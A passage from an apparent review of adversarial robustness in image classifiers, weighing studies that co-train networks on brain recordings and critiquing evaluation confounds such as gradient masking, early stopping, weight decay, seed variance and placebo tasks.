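The mouse data gave the best result in both norms, but the shuffled data produced about half the gain. The gains are also very small in absolute terms. The best L∞ figure is about a ninth of the usual 8/255 budget, so the network would probably have almost no robust accuracy at that budget. Li and colleagues report 7.4/255 as the comparable figure for adversarial training.

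They later ran seven attacks in four norms on updated networks and argued that gradient masking was unlikely because L0 attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels, worked equally well on all the networks. But the figure caption contradicts this, listing L0 among the norms in which the mouse data improved robustness. The tests also lack a gradient-free check, since all seven attacks use gradients. Still, the L2 boundary attack uses logits, so saturated probabilities are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

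Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used the prediction design with 458 V1 neurons from two macaques. They first trained a network on the monkeys' responses to about 24,000 images, then used it to generate responses to the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. Finally, they trained a VGG-19 to classify the images and to predict, from one of its early layers, the generated responses.

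The main tests used 14 common corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Training on the monkey data improved accuracy on nine of the 14, while training on shuffled responses gave no benefit. These tests measure robustness to corruption, so they don't establish resistance to an attacker.

Another experiment by Safarani and colleagues supports the idea behind the method. They trained a network on corrupted images, then used its responses to clean images in place of the monkey data. A second network learned to predict these responses and became nearly as robust to the corruptions as the first, although it never saw a corrupted image. A network can therefore gain some robustness by learning to predict a more robust network's responses to clean images. The experiment does not show whether this also works for adversarial robustness or whether brain recordings contain the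 necessary information.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. They measured the match with centred kernel alignment, which scores how well two sets of image similarities agree. Li and colleagues note that the loss they used is close to this measure for moderate similarities. The IT-trained networks made errors more like people's and resisted white-box attacks better, though white-box results like these still need a gradient-free check. In the 2023 conference version, Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets to extend the gains.

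### A study with human EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Unlike recording from individual neurons, it doesn't require surgery, so researchers can collect data from people more easily and cheaply. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG recordings from ten people who viewed 16,540 photographs in 1,654 categories. They trained on nine of the ten photographs in each category and kept the tenth for testing.

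They selected 17 electrodes at the back of the head, where visual signals are strongest, and 100 time points from 0.2 seconds before each image appeared to 0.8 seconds after. The network therefore had to predict 1,700 numbers per image. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The team attached 24 versions of the EEG branch to it, which differed in layer type (dense, recurrent, transformer or attention) and in which ResNet blocks they connected to. They trained each version separately on data from each of the 10 people, with three random seeds, which gave 720 networks.

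Training set the balance between the two tasks automatically by minimising

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{EEG}}}{2\delta_1^2}+\frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\delta_2^2}+\log\delta_1+\log\delta_2 .$$

The program adjusts δ₁ and δ₂ along with the network's weights. For a fixed EEG loss, the best value of δ₁² equals that loss, so a task whose loss stays high gets less weight. The logarithms stop the program from reducing both task weights to zero.

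The team then attacked the 1,654 test images with PGD under L∞ and L2 budgets and with the Carlini–Wagner attack under L2. They defined the gain at each budget as

$$\text{gain}(\varepsilon)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{with EEG}}(\varepsilon)-\text{accuracy}_{\text{baseline}}(\varepsilon),$$

where the baseline was a ResNet-50 trained only to classify. They averaged the gains over the larger budgets, the ten people and the three seeds. The table summarises the results for the 24 architectures in percentage points.

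| Attack | Smallest gain | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

The same architecture had the largest gain under all three attacks. Its EEG branch, made of dense layers, combined features from the third and fourth blocks of the ResNet.

Architectures that predicted EEG better also tended to gain more robustness. The link was strongest for signals from 0.09 to 0.14 seconds after the image appeared. Prediction was most accurate at electrodes over the early visual cortex, but the robustness gain correlated more strongly with accuracy at electrodes slightly further forward, over the parieto-occipital region.

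Guo and colleagues repeated the training with shuffled EEG and with two kinds of random numbers. All these signals also gave some robustness, though less than the real EEG. The team leaves open the question of which statistical properties of the signals help the network.

### How much do the EEG results establish?

Every architecture had a positive average gain under every attack, so luck in a single training run can't explain the result. But if the baseline was a single network that happened to score low, all 720 gains would be too high. The three seeds also changed only the starting weights of the EEG branch, because every classifier began from ImageNet weights.

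The control results weaken the case that information from the brain caused the gain. Shuffling breaks the link between each image and its response, so whatever gain remains can't come from the brain's response to that image. The comparison between real and false signals also used the architecture, out of 24, that had gained most with real EEG. This choice favours the real signal, although averaging over 30 networks reduces the effect of chance.

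The evidence linking EEG prediction to robustness is weaker than a sample of 720 networks would provide. Guo and colleagues describe values of 0.53 to 0.61 as correlations across those networks, but a figure labels them as R², the square of the correlation. Recalculating from their table of 24 architecture averages gives correlations of about 0.72 to 0.78, with squares of 0.51 to 0.61. The published values therefore appear to be R² values across the 24 averages. They are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the length and position of the time window to maximise them.

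The correlation also doesn't show that better EEG prediction causes robustness. The architectures differ in which blocks the EEG branch connects to, and this could affect EEG prediction and robustness separately. The best EEG predictor, a transformer, had a correlation of 0.309 with the recorded signals and gained 5.3 points under L2 PGD. The most robust architecture predicted EEG slightly less well, at 0.296, but gained 8.0 points.

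The size of the gain also depends on clean accuracy. If the EEG network's clean accuracy is 3 percentage points higher than the baseline's, it will also score 3 points higher under an attack too weak to change any predictions. This matters most under L∞, where the smallest budget in the average is 0.00008 of the pixel range, or about 0.02/255. Subtracting the difference in clean accuracy, or comparing the networks only on images both classify correctly, would separate this effect from robustness.

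Most of the L∞ budgets are far below 4/255, the usual budget for images of this size. Seven of the ten budgets in the average are at most 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual budget. These seven are also smaller than one step of colour in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked image would usually erase the change. The L2 budget of 1, which Guo and colleagues call high, is also modest. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, it changes each value by about 0.66/255.

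The PGD attacks may also have been too short. Under L∞, the program took 40 steps of one-thirtieth of the budget, so no value could move more than 1.33 times the budget. If the attack started at a random point, as PGD usually does, about a third of the values could not have reached the far edge of the allowed range. The L2 attack had a similar limit, with 50 steps of one-fortieth of the budget.

Guo and colleagues report no AutoAttack or black-box results. The gain under Carlini–Wagner makes saturated cross-entropy a less likely explanation, because that attack uses logits, but both attacks depend on gradients and could both fail on a rugged loss surface. Running AutoAttack on the EEG, shuffled-EEG and baseline networks at several budgets up to 4/255 would answer most of these questions. Guo and colleagues have released their code, and they mention a parallel project that used the same EEG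 recordings and tested its networks only with FGSM.

### Are brain-like networks harder to attack?

If resemblance to the brain makes networks more robust, existing networks that resemble it more should tend to be more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 ImageNet models with AutoAttack and measured their resemblance to the brain with Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with neural recordings and human behaviour. The models' average similarity to the neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy.

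Hoak and colleagues expanded the survey to 144 models in the version published in January 2026, and the link weakened. The table gives the share of variation in robust accuracy that each average score explains.

| L∞ budget | Neural similarity | Behavioural similarity | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1/255 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

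None of the three links is statistically significant at 1/255, a quarter of the standard budget. Part of the link at the smallest budget may come from clean accuracy, since a classifier that gets more clean images right also tends to get more right under a weak attack. At larger budgets, ordinary networks have probably lost most of their accuracy, so there is less variation for any score to explain.

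Some individual measures had higher correlations with robustness than the averages did, particularly those concerning texture and shape. Robust models' responses to textures were more like those recorded in V2, the visual area after V1. These models also relied more on shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. But with 105 measures and three budgets, some strong correlations would appear by chance. Measures based on human brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness.

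The survey can't show what training on brain data would do. Some of its models were trained adversarially, which could change both their robustness and how they process textures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined the effect of adversarial training in nine networks from RobustBench. Their representations differed from those of ordinary networks but were no more similar to recordings from macaque V4 and IT, two later visual areas.

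Both versions of the survey left out all seven VOneNets, a family of networks designed to imitate the brain. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, after finding that networks that more closely matched the primate primary visual cortex (V1) were more robust to attack. A VOneNet puts a hand-designed simulation of V1 in front of an ordinary image network and adds random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons.

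Hoak and colleagues could not run AutoAttack on these seven models and attribute this to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets. This is plausible, because three of AutoAttack's four components need gradients, and a model that doesn't supply usable ones could also cause PGD to miss adversarial examples. But an attack that doesn't run doesn't measure robustness. AutoAttack could also have failed because of incompatible software or the added noise, since its standard version is for models without randomness. An evaluator could check whether robustness was overestimated by running Square Attack and a gradient attack that averages over the noise.

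Leaving out VOneNets also affects the survey's results, because they were among the best-known brain-like networks reported to be robust. If the original results are right, the omission weakened the measured link between neural similarity and robustness. If the networks are fragile, including them would probably have weakened the link further.

### Attacking monkey neurons

Training on brain data makes most sense if neurons resist adversarial changes to images. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this at 21 recording sites in the IT cortex of a macaque, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They measured how much they could change a site's response by altering an image within an L2 budget, then divided that by the normal variation in the site's response to different images. They did the same for units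 in the last layer before the output of several ImageNet networks.

The team could not get gradients from the monkey's brain, so they trained a substitute network to predict its neurons' responses. They used this network to generate adversarial images, then showed them to the monkey among clean images. Each day's recordings improved the substitute for the next day. At an L2 budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

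The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favoured the neurons, because the team attacked the artificial networks directly, with up to 100 random starts, and better attacks on the neurons could only raise their measured sensitivity.

Very small changes to the images had large effects on the responses. In a separate test at a budget of 1, people detected the change 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A budget of slightly over 2.5 was enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. At a budget of 10, attacked images produced an average of 310 nerve impulses per second, compared with 216 for images from the favourite categories.

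These results make it doubtful that copying individual IT neurons would make a network more robust than adversarial training already does. Copying them could still improve on ordinary training, because the neurons were far less sensitive than an ordinary network. However, the study measured individual sites, and vision depends on many neurons together. Guo, Lee and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors across the whole population or in a later area. If a later area does correct them, training on IT responses alone would miss the source of the robustness. Guo, Lee and colleagues also suggest that monkeys' object recognition may be less robust than researchers have assumed.

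### Brain-inspired dynamics without brain data

A September 2026 paper, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reports much larger gains from a brain-inspired design that uses no recordings. Its method, oscillatory predictive learning, replaces ordinary units with small rotating vectors called oscillators. Each oscillator pulls its neighbours towards a consistent pattern, which might stop a small disturbance from growing. Before learning to classify, the network trains on a self-supervised task, using one altered copy of an image to predict the representation of another.

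The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.63% at 8/255, above the 75.28% of the best model in Bunzel's survey. The network has 86.8% clean accuracy, and training it took about 1/358 as much computation as training a leading adversarially trained model. However, the two robust accuracies come from different tests. The oscillators start in random positions, so the evaluation used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which runs two gradient attacks and averages 20 gradients per step. This version omits FAB, Square Attack and the targeted attacks.

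The paper reports several further tests, and one of them undermines the headline figure.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.1% |
| Square Attack | 81.8% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

Adversarial images made on a different network fooled the model more often than images made using its own gradients. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, and the model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.6%. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy to images made on an ordinarily trained copy, while this model lost 16.

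The model passes the Square Attack check, which the paper cites as evidence against masking, but the transfer result shows that the gradient attacks still missed many adversarial examples. The paper also takes the steady fall in accuracy under longer PGD attacks as a sign that the gradients are informative. The fall does show that they contain some information, but not that they guide attacks to most of the model's errors.

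The self-supervised task also helped less under the transfer attack than under AutoAttack. It raised the oscillator network's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.6% under AutoAttack, a gain of 11.6 points, but only from 67.1% to 70.6% under the transfer attack, a gain of 3.5 points. The same kind of pre-training gave an ordinary ResNet-50 no robustness, so any benefit depends on the oscillators.

Other results in the paper suggest that training is unstable. Increasing each oscillator from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.1% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. The paper attributes this to looser coupling between oscillators, but a change in how well the attacks work could also contribute. In a table of further experiments, two runs with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1%. One version without randomness scored 76.8%. Because it always gives the same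 output for the same image, anyone with the trained model could test it with the standard AutoAttack, including the targeted attacks.

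## What besides gradient masking could explain a gain?

If a gain survives strong attacks adapted to the model, one network is more robust than the other, but the content of the auxiliary task may not be the reason. To test whether it is, a researcher needs networks that differ only in that content. Suppose predicting depth makes a network more robust by stopping it from memorising its training images, and predicting random numbers does this equally well. The gain then doesn't come from learning about depth.

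### Stopping before robustness declines

In ordinary training, extra passes through the data rarely harm accuracy on new images. In adversarial training they can reduce robust accuracy, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 under ten-step PGD shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. By the end of training, its robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although the network kept improving on attacked training images. When they continued training a published ImageNet network, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

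The 8.2-point fall on CIFAR-10 is larger than the 5.6-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the rotation task. A researcher who stops one network at its peak and trains the other to the end could therefore produce a gain of that size without any new method.

Early stopping explains the gain reported for TRADES. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the original Mądry network, but its training had stopped soon after the learning rate dropped. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from standard adversarial training when they also stopped early, using the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

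An auxiliary task could also slow the decline without raising the peak. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, works this way. In Rice and colleagues' tests on a smaller network, robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% with cutout, compared with 44.8% for the best setting of an ordinary penalty on large weights. But the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) had 53.3% robust accuracy with either cutout or plain adversarial training.

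### Weight decay and other settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings of 21 published methods. The number of passes through the data ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size from 32 to 256. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero.

Weight decay had a surprisingly large effect on robustness. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%, while clean accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 86.1%. Equal clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that two networks had equally good training settings.

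The table shows AutoAttack results from Pang and colleagues for two training methods on the same architecture.

| Weight decay | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads the standard method by 2.2 points when both use the lower setting and by 1.6 when both use the higher one. Its lead grows to 5.1 points if only TRADES uses the higher setting, but it trails by about 1.3 if only the standard method does.

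The optimiser, batch size and learning rate also affect robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18, switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. On a larger network, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5%. A designer who adds a second copy of each batch for an auxiliary task may also change the batch size or learning rate, which could itself affect the measured gain.

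### More data, larger networks and more computation

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They changed one factor at a time and tested the networks at 8/255 with a combination of Auto-PGD and a targeted attack. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

| Change to the baseline | Robust accuracy | Gain |
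|---|---|---|
| None (36 million weights) | 50.8% | |
| Train on attacks of 9.6/255 | 51.8% | 1.0 |
| Average the weights over recent updates | 52.2% | 1.4 |
| Use a network with 186 million weights | 52.9% | 2.1 |
| Add 500,000 images | 58.4% | 7.6 |

Combining four existing components (TRADES, weight averaging, a different activation function and a network with 267 million weights) gave 57.1% without extra images, 6.3 points above the baseline.

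The 500,000 extra images came from a large web collection, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labeled them. When Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select and label the same number of images, robust accuracy rose by another 0.7 points. Doubling the number to a million then lowered it slightly. Two methods that each used 500,000 extra images may therefore not have had equally useful data.

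Extra images can also remove the need for early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting disappeared when training included 500,000 such images. An auxiliary task that adds photographs to the training set could help in the same way, whatever the network has to predict about them.

Synthetic images can have similar benefits. In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), they improved a ResNet-18's clean accuracy and its average robustness over many attacks, but not its robustness to every attack. A fair comparison has to match the images, the number of attacked copies and the number of updates. Mao and colleagues' street-scene comparison, for example, did not match the number of updates.

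### Gains that come from clean accuracy

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. Suppose two networks have clean accuracies of 80% and 84%, and 60% of each network's correctly classified images survive. Their robust accuracies are then 48% and 50.4%. The second network scores higher only because it classifies more clean images correctly, and its correct answers are no harder to overturn.

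As with the EEG networks, clean accuracy affects robust accuracy most at small budgets. When Kucer and colleagues trained networks against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, adding the rotation task on unattacked copies gave the same pattern as in their L∞ tests. The task raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 90.6%, and robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 from 78.5% to 78.8%. But it lowered robust accuracy from 64.5% to 62.2% at a budget of 0.5, and from 34.1% to 28.8% at 1.0. Testing only at 0.25 would have shown a small gain in robustness, even though the task reduced robustness at larger budgets.

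Higher clean accuracy doesn't always bring higher accuracy under attack. Pang and colleagues changed how networks normalised their internal values while training attacks were being generated. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures, but accuracy under AutoAttack changed by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Researchers should therefore report the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, as well as robust accuracy.

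### Favourable checkpoints and lucky runs

Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the test images inflates the reported robust accuracy, though the error can be small. Rice and colleagues got 53.3% robust accuracy on the test set when they chose the checkpoint this way, and 53.1% when they chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set.

Choosing the best checkpoint can raise the reported score more when a method makes training less steady. With extra unlabelled images, Rice and colleagues' network averaged 52.9% robust accuracy over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, while its best checkpoint reached 59.8%. That peak may be genuine, but confirming it requires images that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

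The attack used to choose a checkpoint also matters, because a weak attack can favour checkpoints with masked gradients, as in the unstable TRADES runs. One of Gowal and colleagues' networks trained with a method called MART had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

Training the same network again with a different random seed also changes the result. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and report a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 in clean accuracy. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs of standard adversarial training. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) gives a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points for L∞ attacks over four runs. If a team trains ten networks with a standard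 deviation of 0.5 points and reports the best, it will overstate the average by about 0.8 points.

These figures suggest that chance alone rarely produces a five-point gain when adversarial training is stable, though the TRADES runs show that it isn't always stable. Results vary far less between repeated attacks on the same network than between training runs, as Croce and colleagues found for AutoAttack, so repeating the attack can't replace retraining the network.

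Certified robustness can vary much more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and tried to prove their robustness on 100 images. The standard deviation across networks was 0.06 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for certified accuracy. They also list 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals.

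The 28.9-point figure is probably a poor estimate of the noise in those papers. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas the papers were about improving certified robustness. They also got this figure at a budget of 0.007, where certified accuracy falls steeply, from an average of 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. A slight difference between two networks could therefore produce a large difference in score. The result is still a good reason to measure the variation for each method instead of assuming it is small.

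### Placebo tasks

A placebo task keeps the extra output and the extra loss but removes the information that is supposed to help. The simplest version shuffles the targets, so each image gets another image's depth map or brain response, while the overall distribution of targets stays the same. Another version uses random numbers with the same averages, variances and correlations as the real targets.

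Placebos are likely to have some effect. The second loss sends additional gradients through the shared layers, which can act as noise, change the effective learning rate or take up capacity that the network would otherwise use for memorising. Nakhleh (2024) found that training simple networks to predict random Gaussian labels alongside their main task made their main output smoother on average than weight decay did. The output's average gradient was smaller, which also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies a simplified setting in which the auxiliary task leaves the best solution to the main task unchanged but still affects generalisation by changing the course of training.

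Placebos do not always help. *ALOHA* (2019) added uninformative targets to a malware detector: a random label computed from each file's contents, and two copies of the main label. The results suggested that an auxiliary task improves the detector only if it carries relevant information. But this test measured ordinary accuracy rather than robustness, and the shuffled and random signals in the EEG study did give some robustness.

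Lee and Lee ran a placebo test within adversarial training, using ImageNet photographs to help a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5% without the photographs and 50.3% with them and their real labels. It was 49.8% when the training target for the photographs instead gave every CIFAR-10 category the same probability, so about 1.3 of the 1.8 points remained without informative labels. With photographs from CIFAR-100 or Places365, the uninformative target did better than the real labels. The comparison is imperfect because the real labels had their own output layer, while the uninformative target used the main one. The placebo also removed only the labels, so the photographs themselves may still have helped.

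A network can memorise a placebo's false targets only if each image keeps the same target throughout training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used random labels to discourage memorisation and found that fixed labels improved test accuracy but reshuffled ones didn't. Real auxiliary targets are usually fixed, so the placebo's targets should be too.

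Loss weights need the same care. If an algorithm gives less weight to a loss that stays high, as the one in the EEG study does, false targets may get less weight than real ones because they are harder to predict, which would make the placebo a weaker treatment.

The weight of the main loss can also change robustness without any help from the second task. Suppose a designer replaces the classification loss *L* with half of *L* plus half of an auxiliary loss, and leaves the weight decay *w* unchanged. Ignoring the auxiliary part, training now minimises

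$$\tfrac12 L+\tfrac{w}{2}\|\theta\|^2=\tfrac12\big(L+w\|\theta\|^2\big).$$

Halving the weight on the classification loss without changing the weight decay has the same solution as keeping the full loss and doubling the weight decay. In Pang and colleagues' tests, doubling weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points. Guided adversarial training uses loss weights that add up to one, so adding its auxiliary task reduces the weight on the main loss. Its baseline should keep that reduced weight when the auxiliary task is removed.

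### A worked design

A researcher might adversarially train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the auxiliary task of predicting an outline of the main object, which people have drawn for every training image. To test whether the outlines make the model more robust, the researcher could train six versions.

| Version | What the second output learns | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| No task | There is no second output | The ordinary classifier |
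| Blocked task | Real outlines, but its gradient stops before the shared layers | Extra layers, loss weights and computation |
| Random numbers | Numbers with the statistics of real outlines | Having any second target |
| Shuffled outlines | The outline of another image | Realistic targets unrelated to the image |
| Shuffled within category | The outline of another image in the same category | Information about the category |
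| Real outlines | The image's own outline | The full method |

The fifth version is useful because an outline may reveal whether the image shows a horse or a truck. If outlines from other horses work as well as the image's own outline, the task is mostly repeating the category label.

The researcher tries the same number of settings for each version, say 20 combinations of weight decay, learning rate and, where it applies, auxiliary weight. Otherwise the full method might get 20 attempts and the baseline only one. The researcher then chooses settings and checkpoints by running attacks with both cross-entropy and the margin loss on 5,000 images set aside from the training set.

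The final comparison uses ten new seeds. Each seed sets the initial weights of the shared layers and the order of the images for all six versions, which allows the researcher to compare them in pairs. For *n* seeds, let $\bar d$ be the average difference between two versions and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's *t* distribution and is larger for small samples. If each version varies by 0.5 points and pairing doesn't help, $s_d$ is about 0.7.

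| Seeds | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±1.7 points |
| 5 | ±0.9 points |
| 10 | ±0.5 points |
| 20 | ±0.3 points |

Three seeds are too few even when training is steadier than this. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), a study of ordinary accuracy, compared two versions of a model over three paired seeds. The difference was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. These intervals cover variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test images, which needs the separate calculation given earlier.

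The researcher then attacks the classification output of all 60 networks in the same order:

1. Measure clean accuracy.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD from five random starts, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss, and look for signs of masking.
3. Run the standard AutoAttack.
4. Run Square Attack with extra restarts, and transfer adversarial examples from the other five versions.
5. Design an adaptive attack for any weakness that the earlier results suggest, and run it on every version.

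At the 12 hours per network mentioned earlier, AutoAttack alone would take 30 days on one graphics processor, so a smaller team might fully test only the no-task, shuffled and real versions.

The next table uses **invented numbers** to show how a five-point gain might shrink. All figures are robust accuracy under the full set of attacks, and each row includes the corrections from the rows above.

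| Comparison | Comparison network | Real outlines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint of the baseline against the best test checkpoint of the new method | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 |
| Choose both checkpoints on separate images | 47.3% | 49.8% | 2.5 |
| Give both the same tuning budget | 48.6% | 50.2% | 1.6 |
| Match extra layers, loss weights and computation | 48.9% | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| Average ten seeds instead of one run | 48.9% | 49.9% | 1.0 |
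| Use shuffled outlines in the comparison network | 49.6% | 49.9% | 0.3 |

The order of the corrections affects how much of the gain each one seems to remove, because training settings interact. Pang and colleagues found that the benefits of their settings were not simply additive.

With a margin of 0.5 points, the gain in the fifth row is between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the network with the outline task is more robust than the matched baseline. In the last row, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8. If the researcher had decided in advance that the content of the outlines should add at least one point, this result would count against that claim but still allow for a smaller effect. An interval from −0.5 to 1.5 would be inconclusive, and the researcher would need to run more seeds.

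The network trained with real outlines also has to beat the one trained without the outline task. Training on false targets can reduce robust accuracy. If shuffled outlines lowered it from 48.9% to 47.9%, real outlines could beat them by one percentage point without improving on the original 48.9%.

### When the cause doesn't matter

Someone choosing a classifier to use may reasonably care only about the finished network. If it withstands more attacks and its drawbacks are acceptable, it is the better choice even if the gain came from weight decay or a lucky random seed.

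Le and Cao discuss a version of this argument, in which a developer could train many networks and keep the best because a proof of robustness applies to one particular network. They object that this treats the random seed as a setting to tune, and that the advantage may not carry over to other images. To check, they split their 100 test images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. The correlation between halves was above 96% for handwritten digits but as low as 31% for photographs of frost on Mars. Their result is a strong reason to retest the chosen network on new images, but the developer can still use it if it does well on them.

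The cause matters more to someone who has to pay for the auxiliary task or wants to use it on another problem. If shuffled brain recordings work as well as real ones, nobody needs to record brain activity. If the gain came from correcting a poor weight decay setting, it will probably disappear on a network that is already well tuned.

The right baseline also depends on the decision being made. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models was on average 17.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures. A company free to choose any classifier needs the first figure, while a researcher studying how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy should start from the second.
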